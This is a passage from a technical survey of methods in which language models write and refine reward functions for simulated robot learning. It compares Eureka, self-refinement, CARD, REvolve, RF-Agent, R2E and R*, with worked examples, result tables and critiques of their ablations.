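The humanoid's torso height averaged about 1.18 metres at the first checkpoint, when the policy had learned almost nothing, and stayed there. The humanoid may have satisfied the posture term from the start, but the average hardly includes the low torso positions that the term should discourage, because the simulator ends an episode when the humanoid falls. The term may still have affected training. It added over 3 points for every step the humanoid stayed up, which was three quarters of the reward at the first checkpoint. The constant in the advantage formula cancels only if the agent's actions cannot change how long the episode lasts, and here they could. Episodes more than doubled in length by the next checkpoint.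 It is unclear from the log whether the posture term caused this, because the speed term also added some reward at every step.

In a Shadow Hand log, the reward had only one term, for matching the target rotation. From the second checkpoint to the last, this term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 while the task score climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. Someone applying the rule literally would reject the only term the agent was learning from. The term probably stayed flat because each success brings a new target, which makes the mismatch large again. A hand that reaches ten targets can therefore have about the same average mismatch as one that reaches a single target. GPT-4 called the term mostly adequate and kept it.

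In the throwing task, the rotation error stayed at about 2.21 radians, almost exactly the average error for a randomly oriented object ($\pi/2 + 2/\pi \approx 2.21$). The policy had learned nothing about rotation, which the task score ignores, so the rule's interpretation was right in this case.

Rising terms are also hard to interpret. If the gripper's distance and the door's angle both improve, the distance term may have guided the arm to the handle, or the arm may have learned from the angle term and moved closer because it cannot open the door from afar. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the distance term and train again, preferably several times. Some later methods instead compute a credit for each term. A term can also keep improving while performance gets worse. Over the last four checkpoints of the throwing log, the average distance to the goal fell slightly, from 0.23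 to 0.21. The success rate fell from 0.25 to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.03 over the same checkpoints, but GPT-4 described success rates as improving in its analysis.

The lists also don't describe what the agent's movement looked like. People who watched Eureka's humanoid reported a forward squat jump, then a duck walk, then hopping on one foot. All of these move the robot forward, so a speed curve would not distinguish them from running. The main criticism of Eureka in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) is that different failures can produce the same numbers. In the paper's example, a humanoid should push a package to a goal while keeping contact with it, but Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package.

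The *RDA* method adds a model that analyses videos of the policy. On short tabletop tasks, its policies followed the instructions only slightly better than Eureka's, with an average rating of 0.95 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was wider on four humanoid tasks, at 0.70 against 0.47. GPT-4.1 gave these ratings from video, so they depend on another model's judgement. In an early round of the package task, the humanoid succeeded every time by leaning its torso against the box. The reward for hand contact was low, at 0.14 and 0.25 in two logged steps, but a light touch or a single hand on the box could have given similar values. The video analysis identified the torso as the cause, and the next reward function rewarded forward motion only when both hands were touching the box.

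## Refining one reward function at a time

Eureka trains 16 policies in every round, but the smallest version of the loop trains only one. The language model writes a single reward function, a policy trains on it, a script reports the result, and the model rewrites that same function. *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, September 2023) described this version a month before Eureka appeared.

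### Self-refinement

Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 no source code and no example rewards. Their first prompt described the robot, listed the task's goals, and named the variables the reward could use, such as the robot's position and velocity. It also told GPT-4 to use only those variables and to avoid unknown quantities such as desired joint positions.

After training, a script ran the policy 100 times from random starting states and filled in a report template. The report opened with a verdict, "good" if the success rate reached 95% and "bad" otherwise. It then summarised training (when the reward converged, how long episodes lasted, how much reward they earned), listed averages describing the robot's behaviour, and gave the success rate. If the verdict was "bad", GPT-4 received the report along with the earlier ones and redesigned the reward. The loop stopped at the first "good" or after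 five rewrites, and the last reward function was kept.

Each task had a strict definition of success. A running four-legged robot had to move at 2 metres per second or more at every moment from 0.8 seconds until the end of a 5-second run. It also had to keep its body at least half a metre off the ground and stay within 2 metres of a straight line.

This report describes the robot's movement and, unlike Eureka's, has no curves for the individual reward terms. In one task, where a body height below 0.5 metres counts as a fall, the first policy's average height was 0.23 metres, so the robot evidently spent much of its time on the ground. The model has to infer which reward term was responsible.

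The experiments covered nine tasks in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. PPO trained every policy, with settings tuned for the manually written rewards.

| Task | First draft | Final reward | Manual reward | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged robot: hold a set speed | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
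| Four-legged robot: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged robot: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: hold a set speed | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

Two of the nine first drafts worked immediately, and the other seven failed almost completely. Rewriting brought five of those seven above the 95% threshold. The nine searches ran on a laptop and took 33 training runs in total, fewer than half of the 80 in one Eureka search on one task.

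Song and colleagues say that the final rewards match or surpass the manual ones on every task, but the ball-pushing result makes this slightly too generous. Most of the differences are also small. For walking to a target, the results were 85% against 80% on 100 attempts each, which differ by about one standard error, before counting variation between training runs. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 started from nothing and reached roughly the level of the manual reward.

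### What the rewrites changed

For the running task, the first draft was

$$R = v_x + u + (1 - |v_y|) + (1 - |\omega|)$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are forward and sideways speed, $\omega$ is the turning rate, and $u$ is 1 while the body is at least half a metre up. A robot could earn up to 3 points per step just by standing still. The first rewrite doubled the speed term, penalised vertical movement as well as sideways movement, and added a term for small actions, $1 - \bar{a}/2.36$. Here $\bar{a}$ is the average size of the action, and 2.36 was the average action value in the report. Success rose from 10% to 90%.

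The second rewrite doubled the penalty on sideways and vertical movement and replaced 2.36 with the new average, 2.74. Success reached 98%. Song and colleagues describe the change from 2.36 to 2.74 as a larger penalty on excessive actions, but the penalty is divided by this average, so the change makes it about 14% smaller. Eureka's rewrites showed the same mismatch between stated reason and code, and they also raised the score.

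On the ball-pushing task, GPT-4 made much the same edit each time, raising the coefficient on the term for the ball's distance from the hole from 0.4 to 0.5, 1.2, 2.1, 2.8 and finally 4.0. The logged success rates were 0%, 0%, 10%, 82%, 90% and 91%, respectively. (The printed rewrites refer to a variable that the code never defines, so they can't be exactly what ran.) GPT-4 was in effect tuning a weight by hand, with a full training run for each guess. Song and colleagues suggest leaving the weights to AutoRL, Google's weight-tuning method, so that the language model can concentrate on the structure of the reward, but they say this could greatly prolong the process.

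### CARD

CARD (Coder and Evaluator for Automated Reward Design) also rewrites one reward function repeatedly, but it tries to avoid training an agent on every version. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* introduced it in 2024 and appeared in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025.

The Coder is the language model in its writing role. It produces one reward function, and CARD checks that the code works before a policy trains on it. The Evaluator then supplies feedback of three kinds:

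- **Process feedback** describes how training went, much as Eureka's reward reflection does.
- **Trajectory feedback** describes individual attempts by the trained policy. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, step by step.
- **Preference feedback** reports that a new reward function ranks recorded attempts in the wrong order.

Preference feedback can use records of old attempts instead of the training run that process and trajectory feedback require, because whether an attempt succeeded doesn't depend on the reward function. A script can apply a new reward function to each recorded step of an old attempt and add up the rewards.

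The paper calls the check that produces this feedback Trajectory Preference Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Take trajectories from earlier training and sort them into successes and failures.
2. Compute the total reward of each trajectory under the new reward function.
3. Find how often a success earns more than a failure.
4. If the share is at least 0.8, train a policy on the new reward. If it is lower, send preference feedback to the Coder and ask for another rewrite, with no training.

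Counted over all pairs of one success $\tau$ from the set $S$ and one failure $\tau'$ from the set $F$, the share is

$$p = \frac{1}{|S|\,|F|} \sum_{\tau \in S} \sum_{\tau' \in F} \mathbf{1}\big[G_R(\tau) > G_R(\tau')\big]$$

where $G_R$ is the total reward under the new function $R$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

The flawed cabinet-door reward, with 1 point per step on the handle and 50 for opening the door, makes a good test case. Suppose the records contain two successes and three failures:

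| Attempt | Steps touching the handle | Door opened | Total, bonus of 50 | Total, bonus of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | yes | 70 | 270 |
| B | 40 | yes | 90 | 290 |
| C | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | 15 | no | 15 | 15 |
| E | 190 | no | 190 | 190 |

With a bonus of 50, both successes score higher than C and D but lower than E, so four of the six pairs are in the right order. The share is 0.67, and the reward fails the check. A few additions are enough to find this loophole. The Coder might respond by raising the bonus to 250, which puts all six pairs in the right order, and training can start.

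Checking the reward against recorded behaviour would not always catch a loophole. If the records held ten failures and only one clung to the handle, the original reward would put 90% of the pairs in the right order and pass. Training would then push the policy towards that one behaviour, because it earns the most reward. The new reward may also have a loophole that no earlier policy found, and so the records would not include it.

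Passing the check is also weak evidence that an agent can learn from the reward. A sparse reward gets a perfect share even when it is hard to learn from. The comparison needs at least one success, and six of Song and colleagues' nine first drafts led to a success rate of 0%, which would have left no pairs to count. The check is most useful in the middle of a search, when the policy sometimes succeeds and the model is adjusting a reward that partly works.

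### Results and savings

The CARD experiments used 12 tasks from ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, another set of simulated problems for a robot arm. According to the CARD paper, CARD matched or outperformed the competing methods on all 12. On 10 tasks, its policies were comparable to or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards, and on three they were clearly better.

CARD generates fewer reward functions than Eureka and trains fewer policies. It has the language model write one draft and a short series of rewrites, instead of a batch in every round. It trains at most one policy per rewrite, and none when a rewrite fails the preference check. A rejected rewrite therefore requires only one more call to the language model, which in most simulators takes far less compute than a training run.

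CARD returns the last reward function it generated, even if an earlier one did better, which seems like a mistake. On two tasks, performance dropped after a third refinement. Keeping the best reward function so far would require no extra evaluation, since every trained policy already has a success rate.

### What a single line gives up

Repeatedly rewriting one reward function makes the result depend heavily on the first draft, whereas a batch of 16 needs only one good draft. Rewriting with feedback can fix a bad draft, as it did for most of Song and colleagues' tasks, but the rewrites tend to keep the draft's structure.

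Their log for the four-legged robot that should hold a set speed contains a clear example of this. The prompt listed the target velocity among the available variables, but GPT-4's first draft ignored it and fixed the target at 3 metres per second. The three rewrites fixed it at 1, 1 and 2. The final reward reached 96%, but it would presumably fail if the user asked for a different speed. With 16 drafts, there is a fair chance that at least one would have used the variable, but ranking candidates at a single target speed would not particularly favour that draft.

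With one candidate at a time, there is also nothing to compare a new version with except the previous one, and the model usually changes several things at once. When the success rate on the walking task went from 80% to 85% after the last rewrite, the cause could have been the edit (a doubled weight on staying upright) or chance. Batches are noisy too, since luck partly determines which candidate wins, but a poor rewrite in a batch wastes only one of 16 training runs. In one-at-a-time refinement, every later version builds on it.

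Later work suggests that this variation is large. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* found that the average candidate fails and concluded that several runs are necessary to find good ones. Liu and colleagues run three searches per task and keep the best result to offset the randomness of the language model. Both methods test many candidates per search, so randomness should affect a search that tests only five or six candidates in sequence even more.

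### When one line is enough

Refining one reward function at a time makes the most sense when training takes a lot of computation and can't run in parallel. Five rewrites take six training runs, one after another. Eureka's five rounds take up to 80 runs, which a single laptop would have to do in sequence. With enough hardware to train 16 policies at once, Eureka finishes in the time of five runs, so refining one function saves computation but no time.

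A stronger language model should also help, because better first drafts reduce the need for a batch to guard against bad ones. There is little direct evidence for this. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* cuts its Eureka-style baseline to four candidates in total, written by GPT-6 Astra. However, that number was chosen to match the training that the paper's other methods received, and the paper did not test whether four are enough. A direct test would compare refining one reward function at a time with generating them in batches, using the same strong model and the same number of training runs.

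*ENPIRE* (2026) uses a check similar to CARD's on real robots, where training takes the most resources. A coding agent writes a reward that detects from camera images whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and sets targets for precision (the share of detected successes that are real), recall (the share of real successes that the code detects) and speed. The agent then revises its code, for instance by changing how it crops the images, and measures each change against labelled snapshots. It may study its errors, but it may not train on the test snapshots or change how the score is computed. It settled on a geometric test that uses two camera views and meets the speed target of 150 milliseconds.

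The robot doesn't have to practise between revisions, which saves a lot of time. As with CARD, though, the check covers only whether the reward detects success. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general trade-off in newer methods, which replace full training feedback with something narrower but easier to obtain, such as labelled demonstrations. That may be acceptable for the zip tie, where the reward only has to detect success. A shaped reward also has to lead the policy to its first success, and so far only a training run can test that.

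## Choosing which candidates to keep and rewrite

Eureka, as Ma and colleagues designed it, rewrites only the best reward from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Suppose the best candidate scores 5 in the first round, 8 in the second and 6 in the third. All 16 candidates in the third round were attempts to improve the reward that scored 8, and all of them failed. The fourth round still starts from the best of these attempts, which scored 6. In a five-round search, the last 32 training runs therefore all go to descendants of the weaker reward.

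Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object that this is a greedy search and that Ma and colleagues should not call it evolutionary. By their definition, an evolutionary algorithm maintains a population and applies mutation, crossover and selection to it. The label is debatable, since evolution strategies, an older family of algorithms, include versions with a single parent that is replaced every generation. The more important objection is that dropping weaker rewards early wastes the training already done on them, and the search may settle on variants of one mediocre design.

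A runner-up can be worth keeping because parts of it may be useful. In a cabinet-opening task, one reward function might guide the gripper well but reward pulling too little, while another rewards pulling enough but guides the gripper poorly. If neither scores highest in its round, a search that rewrites only the winners can't combine their strengths.

The smallest fix is to replace the parent only when a new candidate beats it. This would keep the reward that scored 8 but still discard the runners-up. REvolve, RF-Agent and R2E all make larger changes.

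### REvolve: separate groups

REvolve divides its rewards into 13 sub-populations, or groups, that evolve mostly on their own. GPT-4 first writes 16 rewards, a policy trains on each, and the program assigns each scored reward to a random group. The search then produces 16 new candidates per round, each in five steps:

1. The program chooses mutation or crossover, with probability one half each.
2. It draws a group at random, giving groups with higher average scores better odds.
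3. It draws one parent from that group for mutation, or two for crossover, again favouring high scores.
4. GPT-4 writes the child. The mutation prompt asks it to change a single reward term, and the crossover prompt asks it to combine the best-performing terms of both parents.
5. A policy trains on the child. The child joins the group if its score is at least the group's average.

Reward functions occasionally move between groups. In the experiments, the search ran for seven rounds and then returned the highest-scoring policy from any group. In the main version, the scores come from people comparing videos. The REvolve Auto version instead uses a task score and statistics on the reward terms, as Eureka does.

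Hazra and colleagues set the threshold in the last step at the group's average score rather than its maximum to preserve variety. In a group with scores of 2, 5 and 8, a child that scores 6 gets in, although it is worse than the best member. The rule also prevents a new member from lowering the group's average. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) restates the rule with a fixed group size, so an accepted child replaces the weakest member. In the example, the 6 would replace the 2 and raise the average from 5 to 6.3.

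Thirteen groups is a lot for 16 initial rewards. If each reward is equally likely to land in any group, about four groups start empty and five start with a single member, so crossover within a group is possible in only four or five of them. In a group of one, the average is that member's score, so a child must score at least as high as its parent to be added. Much of REvolve's early search therefore resembles several parallel greedy searches, which still produce more variety than a single one.

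Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving a simulated car, running with a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. REvolve beat Eureka on all three tasks when both used human ratings, and REvolve Auto beat the automatic version of Eureka. Both methods trained the same number of policies. REvolve's best driving reward also did better than Eureka's in two unfamiliar simulated settings, where new policies trained on it scored 0.86 and 0.68, compared with 0.73 and 0.57 for those trained on Eureka's.

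On the driving task, REvolve did best with both mutation and crossover, second best with crossover alone, and worst with mutation alone. This is some evidence for crossover, but it comes from one task and only two random seeds, because training took too much computation to run more. It also doesn't show that using only mutation hurts Eureka, because Eureka's mutation can rewrite the whole function, while REvolve's changes one term at a time.

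Crossover has little to offer when the parents are nearly identical. Sygkounas and colleagues, from the same group as REvolve, found this to be a common problem when scores alone determine the parents, because a high-scoring candidate often has a slightly edited copy that scores just as well. They draw the first parent by score and the second by a mixture of score and difference:

$$S(f_2 \mid f_1) = \alpha F(f_2) + (1-\alpha)\, d(f_1, f_2)$$

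Here $F$ is the score and $d$ is the number of character edits separating the two programs, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a near copy with a score of 0.9 and a difference of 0.05 gets 0.475. A weaker but quite different candidate, with a score of 0.6 and a difference of 0.7, gets 0.65, so it is more likely to become the second parent.

Their system evolves learning algorithms, so the benefit for reward functions is untested. The distance measure is also crude, because renaming every variable in a program makes it look different without changing what it computes.

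### RF-Agent: a tree of rewards

Gao and colleagues keep every candidate. RF-Agent arranges them in a tree in which each node holds a reward, a short description of its design, its task score and its training log. A rewrite becomes a child of the reward it came from. The rules for growing the tree come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. After the model has written a first layer of rewards, the search repeats four steps:

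1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program moves to the most promising child, then to that node's most promising child, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** The language model writes eight new rewards as children of that node.
3. **Simulation.** A policy trains on each new reward. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs it, whereas Eureka would discard the candidate.
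4. **Back-propagation.** The program updates the value of every node on the path back to the root.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(c) = \frac{Q(c)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + \sigma(v_c)\right)$$

for a child $c$ of parent $p$. The first part rescales the node's value $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1. The square root is large when the search has visited $c$ rarely compared with its siblings, since $N$ counts visits. The last part, $\sigma(v_c)$, comes from the language model, which imagines how an expert would do the task and rates how well the reward matches. That rating gives the search something to go on early in a hard task, when every policy scores close to zero.

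The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0. Suppose a parent has 40 visits, 32 to child A and 8 to child B, and their rescaled values are 1 and 0.85, respectively. Leaving out the model's ratings, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.19 when $\lambda = 0.35$, so the search explores B. If only $\lambda$ changes, to 0.1, A scores 1.05 and B scores 0.95, so the search returns to A, the stronger branch.

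Back-propagation lets a weak reward gain value from its descendants. The update is

$$Q(s) \leftarrow 0.3\,Q(s) + 0.7\max_{c} Q(c)$$

where the maximum runs over the children of $s$. If a reward with value 2 has a child with value 10, its own value rises to 7.6. A parent of that reward with value 1 then rises to 5.6. In Eureka and REvolve, a reward's chance of becoming a parent depends on its own score or its group's average, so a poor reward gets no direct credit for leading to a good one.

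The eight children come from five different prompts. Two children change the parent's structure, for instance by adding a term, and two change only its parameters. Another two combine the parent with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree. One child comes from a prompt that lists the parent's ancestors in order and asks the model to work out which changes helped. For the last child, the prompt shows the model randomly chosen rewards from other branches and asks for a reward with a different structure.

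On seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 candidates per method, RF-Agent averaged a human-normalised score of 2.68 with GPT-4o, against 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve Auto. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 1.70. Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for a four-legged robot that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. When the robot had to run to a checkpoint and return, RF-Agent's policies scored 0.82, REvolve's 0.63 and Eureka's 0.52. When it had to lie on its back, the scores were closer, with RF-Agent at 0.73, REvolve at 0.59 and Eureka at 0.64.

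It is less clear that the tree itself deserves the credit. With 80 candidates and eight per expansion, the selection formula makes only about ten choices in a whole search. Replacing it with a greedy, depth-first or breadth-first rule caused a significant loss on at least one of three tasks, which falls short of a loss on all of them. The choice of prompts had a measurable effect too:

| Prompts available | Ant (run) | Allegro hand |
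|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | 5.13 | 18.76 |
| Crossover and ancestors | 4.85 | 19.21 |
| Mutation and crossover | 5.77 | 21.90 |
| Mutation and ancestors | 5.94 | 21.26 |
| Mutation, crossover and ancestors | 6.08 | 22.19 |
| All five prompts | 6.22 | 22.52 |

The complete method's scores had standard deviations of 0.90 and 1.83 across training runs, so the last four rows are hard to tell apart. In the table, as in REvolve's test, mutation and crossover together work better than mutation alone. The prompt that requires a different structure adds only about 2%.

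A simpler feature of RF-Agent had a larger effect on the Allegro hand. The model describes its design before writing the code and corrects the description afterwards, so that later prompts contain an accurate summary. Removing both steps lowered the score from 22.52 to 14.64 on the Allegro hand and from 6.22 to 4.96 on Ant. Any of the other search methods could use these steps without building a tree.

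### R2E: an elite pool and three roles

R2E, the method of Chang and colleagues, has a much smaller memory, an elite pool of the five best rewards from all rounds so far. A new candidate enters only if it beats the worst of the five, which it then replaces. The first round works like Eureka's, with 16 candidates from one general prompt. In later rounds, candidates come from three prompts, which Chang and colleagues call roles.

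The Explorer prompt contains the best reward in the pool and another drawn at random. It presents both as conventional and includes instructions to write a reward that differs in at least one important behaviour. The Guardian prompt contains only the best reward, with instructions to make the cautious repairs described earlier, such as rescaling terms that are out of balance. The Evolver prompt is for crossover between the best reward and another member chosen at random. The model is instructed to inherit at least one useful term from each parent and make one to three small changes.

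R2E is greedier than REvolve in one respect, because every prompt after the first round includes the best reward so far. Variety comes from the second reward in the prompt and from the instructions.

The mix of roles follows a fixed schedule. In round $t$ of $T$, with $N$ candidates per round, the number of Explorer candidates is

$$N_{\text{Explorer}}(t) = \left\lceil N\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)\right\rceil$$

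and the other two roles share the rest. With 16 candidates and five rounds, this gives:

| Round | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In a published example, the roles revise rewards for a task where two hands lift a pot by its handles. The first round scored zero. One reward from that round gave up to 0.5 points per step for keeping the pot still, even if it had never left the table. The Explorer's version paid for stillness only near the goal and added a bonus for upward movement while the pot was low. The Guardian kept those terms, made several of them fade more slowly with distance, and capped the upward bonus. The Evolver then merged this reward with another from the pool, in which the goal term switched on only once the pot was high enough.

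Crossover also copied a mistake into the merged reward. One term is meant to discourage unnecessary hand movement after the grasp, but the code measures the distance between hands and handles, so the term mostly repeats the grasping reward. The prompt template also misleadingly describes the pool's rewards as high-performing, even though this pool began with failures. The model still received statistics showing their poor results.

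On the Allegro hand, Explorer candidates averaged 4.9, with a wide spread, while Evolver candidates averaged 17.7 and Guardian candidates 18.8. Chang and colleagues take this to confirm that the roles behave as intended. Timing probably explains some of the difference, because half the Explorer candidates come in the second round, when the pool is weakest, and most Guardian candidates come in the last two rounds.

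#### The ablations

Chang and colleagues removed parts of the method on Ant and Shadow Hand. Replacing the pool with Eureka's rule made the search unstable and lowered its results. Removing all the roles, or any single one, also hurt results. The Guardian mattered most on Shadow Hand.

The scheduling test compared the changing mix with a constant one of five Explorers, five Guardians and six Evolvers:

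| Schedule | Ant | Cabinet | Allegro hand | Pen (remove the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.58 ± 0.30 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 20.72 ± 1.97 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| Changing | 7.26 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 23.45 ± 0.72 | 0.90 ± 0.09 |

Over four rounds, the constant mix uses 20 Explorers, 20 Guardians and 24 Evolvers, and the changing mix uses 24, 20 and 20. Since the totals for each type are almost the same, the difference in results should come mainly from the order. The Ant result also suggests that the order is important to R2E's advantage over Eureka, which reached 6.59 on Ant in the same paper, level with R2E on the constant schedule. However, the ± figures come from retraining the final reward five times, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole search were run again.

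Pool size had an even larger effect:

| Rewards kept | Ant | Cabinet | Allegro hand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.86 | 0.86 | 23.27 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 7.26 | 1.00 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 6.78 | 0.74 | 22.77 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 5.55 | 0.76 | 21.66 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 3.84 | 0.52 | 18.16 | 0.56 |

Chang and colleagues explain that a small pool lacks variety and a large one supplies poor parents. The arithmetic supports the second claim. A pool of 16 holds the entire first round, including its failures. The Explorer and Evolver prompts take their second reward uniformly at random from the other 15 members, so the chance of getting one of the next four best is 4 in 15, whereas a pool of five guarantees it. REvolve limits this problem by choosing parents according to score, so the result doesn't imply that large populations are always harmful.

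The score of 3.84 on Ant calls for some caution because it is lower than the 4.83 that a single round of 16 candidates achieved without any rewriting. A pool never drops its best member, so a longer search should not normally end up worse than its first round. The standard deviation of 3.04 suggests that the reward trained well in some runs and badly in others, so one lucky run may have put it at the top of the pool.

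### What memory and variety cost

All three methods keep good rewards for more than one round and deliberately retain some candidates that differ from the current best. The table below compares their average human-normalised scores on Isaac Gym with Eureka's. The averages are calculated from the published task averages and exclude the cabinet task, because the tiny denominator in its normalised score would inflate them.

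| Test | Model | Eureka | REvolve Auto | RF-Agent | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 | – |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 | – |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

In each row, the best method is the one the paper introduces. REvolve Auto scores about the same as Eureka throughout, so a population with crossover does not reliably beat a greedy search in these tests. RF-Agent's lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.42 with the small model to 0.15 with the larger one, which suggests that a careful search partly makes up for a weaker language model. R2E's lead over Eureka on Ant also shrinks, from 2.3 with Qwen3-Coder-Flash to 0.9 with GPT-5.4. Its lead on Shadow Hand grows, but both methods score close to zero there with the smaller model.

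RF-Agent, REvolve and R2E need no more training runs than Eureka for the same number of candidates. RF-Agent's prompts are longer because they include more history. On Ant, it used about 258,000 input tokens, against 82,000 for Eureka and 162,000 for REvolve, although its total cost was only $0.32. REvolve stores its old policies, which takes about 2.5 GB per round. R2E needs the number of rounds in advance to set its schedule, and it uses 24 of its 80 training runs on Explorer candidates, most of which may do badly.

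Keeping candidates for many rounds also preserves lucky scores. If 80 equally good rewards were each trained once, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest score would on average be about 2.2 points too high. Eureka drops a lucky winner from its prompt after one round. An elite pool can keep it as a parent until the end, and a slightly better reward with an ordinary score may never displace it. Retraining the pool's members before using them as parents would help, but would leave room for fewer new candidates.

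Using several models to write the rewards can also add variety, but a small test by Chang and colleagues found no benefit. Switching between Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.6-sol-max from round to round gave 7.75 on Ant, while GPT-5.6-sol-max alone gave 7.99.

The best independent comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which reimplemented earlier methods in one framework and gave them equal training budgets. REvolve was the strongest of six published methods on three of four groups of tasks and came second to RDA, the method with video analysis, on the fourth. The other methods were hard to tell apart. In separate tests of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped. One was including the last four turns of the search in the prompt, a simple form of memory.

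The same paper then introduces ERA-S, a greedy search that keeps its best reward until a new one beats it. ERA-S outperformed REvolve across 21 tasks. The two methods differ in other ways, including ERA-S's use of a design description like RF-Agent's and a different rule for choosing the final policy from each training run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the best reward. The result does show that a search can beat the strongest published population method while rewriting only one parent at a time.

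## Weighting and reusing individual reward terms

An elite pool preserves only whole reward functions, so it loses a good term when the function containing it scores badly. For example, if a reward function for a cabinet task has an excellent grip term but a faulty door term, the candidate scores 0 and the search discards the grip term with the rest of the code.

Rewriting can also damage a function that already works. In most of the methods described so far, the language model rewrites the entire function in every round, including the parts meant to stay the same. If each of five terms independently had a 90% chance of being preserved, all five would be preserved only 59% of the time. The new version's score would not show which change had done the damage.

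### Structure and weights

Most generated rewards have the form of a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

Here $m_k$ is a reward term, which many papers call a module, and $w_k$ is its weight. A language model's general knowledge helps a lot in choosing the terms, which is a search over programs. For example, the model can guess that a cabinet reward should mention the handle. This knowledge is little help in deciding whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.5. But the weights are only a few numbers, and similar weights tend to give similar results, so an ordinary numerical optimiser can use the results of earlier settings to choose new ones.

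In the usual loop, the language model both writes the reward terms and sets their weights. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from later rounds, and suggests that this is because the model by then mostly adjusts coefficients and makes few large structural changes. In an extreme case, Song and colleagues' ball-pushing search, GPT-4 used five rewrites to raise one coefficient.

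Some methods therefore have the language model write the terms and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the numerical values. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries settings that look either promising or very uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both take this approach. The second paper reports that Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster on average than the language model alone on Isaac Gym tasks.

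*ERFSL* (2026) still lets the language model adjust the weights but gives it a better starting point. The model writes one term for each user requirement, and the system tests and corrects each term separately. The system then calculates the values the terms produce and picks five sets of weights that put those values on the same scale. The model then starts adjusting the weights in response to training results.

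### R\*: swapping terms and fitting weights

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, also separate structure from weights, and they fit the weights without training a policy on every setting.

To search over reward structure, R\* keeps a population of reward functions whose code is divided into modules. The language model handles mutation, and a script handles crossover by copying a term from one stored reward into another. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a quarter of each batch comes from this kind of crossover. Because the copy is exact, a good term can't be altered by mistake, as it might be when GPT-4 merges rewards in REvolve. However, the copied term may be on a quite different scale from the other terms in its new reward.

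The weights, and any other numbers in the code, then go through a separate procedure:

1. The language model writes several critic functions. Each is a program that compares two short segments of recorded behaviour and picks the better one.
2. The critics vote on many pairs of segments. *R\** keeps a label if at least three of five critics agree.
3. An optimiser adjusts the numbers in the reward function so that the preferred segments earn more.

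The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into preferences:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

where $G$ is a segment's total reward. The optimiser minimises $-\log P$ for the segment the critics preferred. Gradient descent works here, unlike in the outer loop, because the critics' labels take the place of the task score $F$ and $P$ changes smoothly with the weights.

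For example, suppose a cabinet reward gives 0.1 for each step of contact with the handle, plus 0.5 times the door's angle at each step. In segment A, the arm touches the handle for 20 steps, and the door's angles over those steps add up to 4. In segment B, the arm touches the handle for 50 steps and the door stays shut. A scores 4 and B scores 5, so the formula gives A only a 27% chance of being better. If the critics prefer A, one gradient step of size 0.001 lowers the contact weight to 0.078 and raises the angle weight to 0.503. This raises A's chance to 42% without training an agent.

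The labels are the weak point because the same language model writes the critics and the rewards, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both, and voting would not remove it. When five critics choose between two segments without ties, at least three always agree, so the threshold excludes pairs only if critics can abstain or call a draw. A good fit, like a pass in CARD's check, also doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward.

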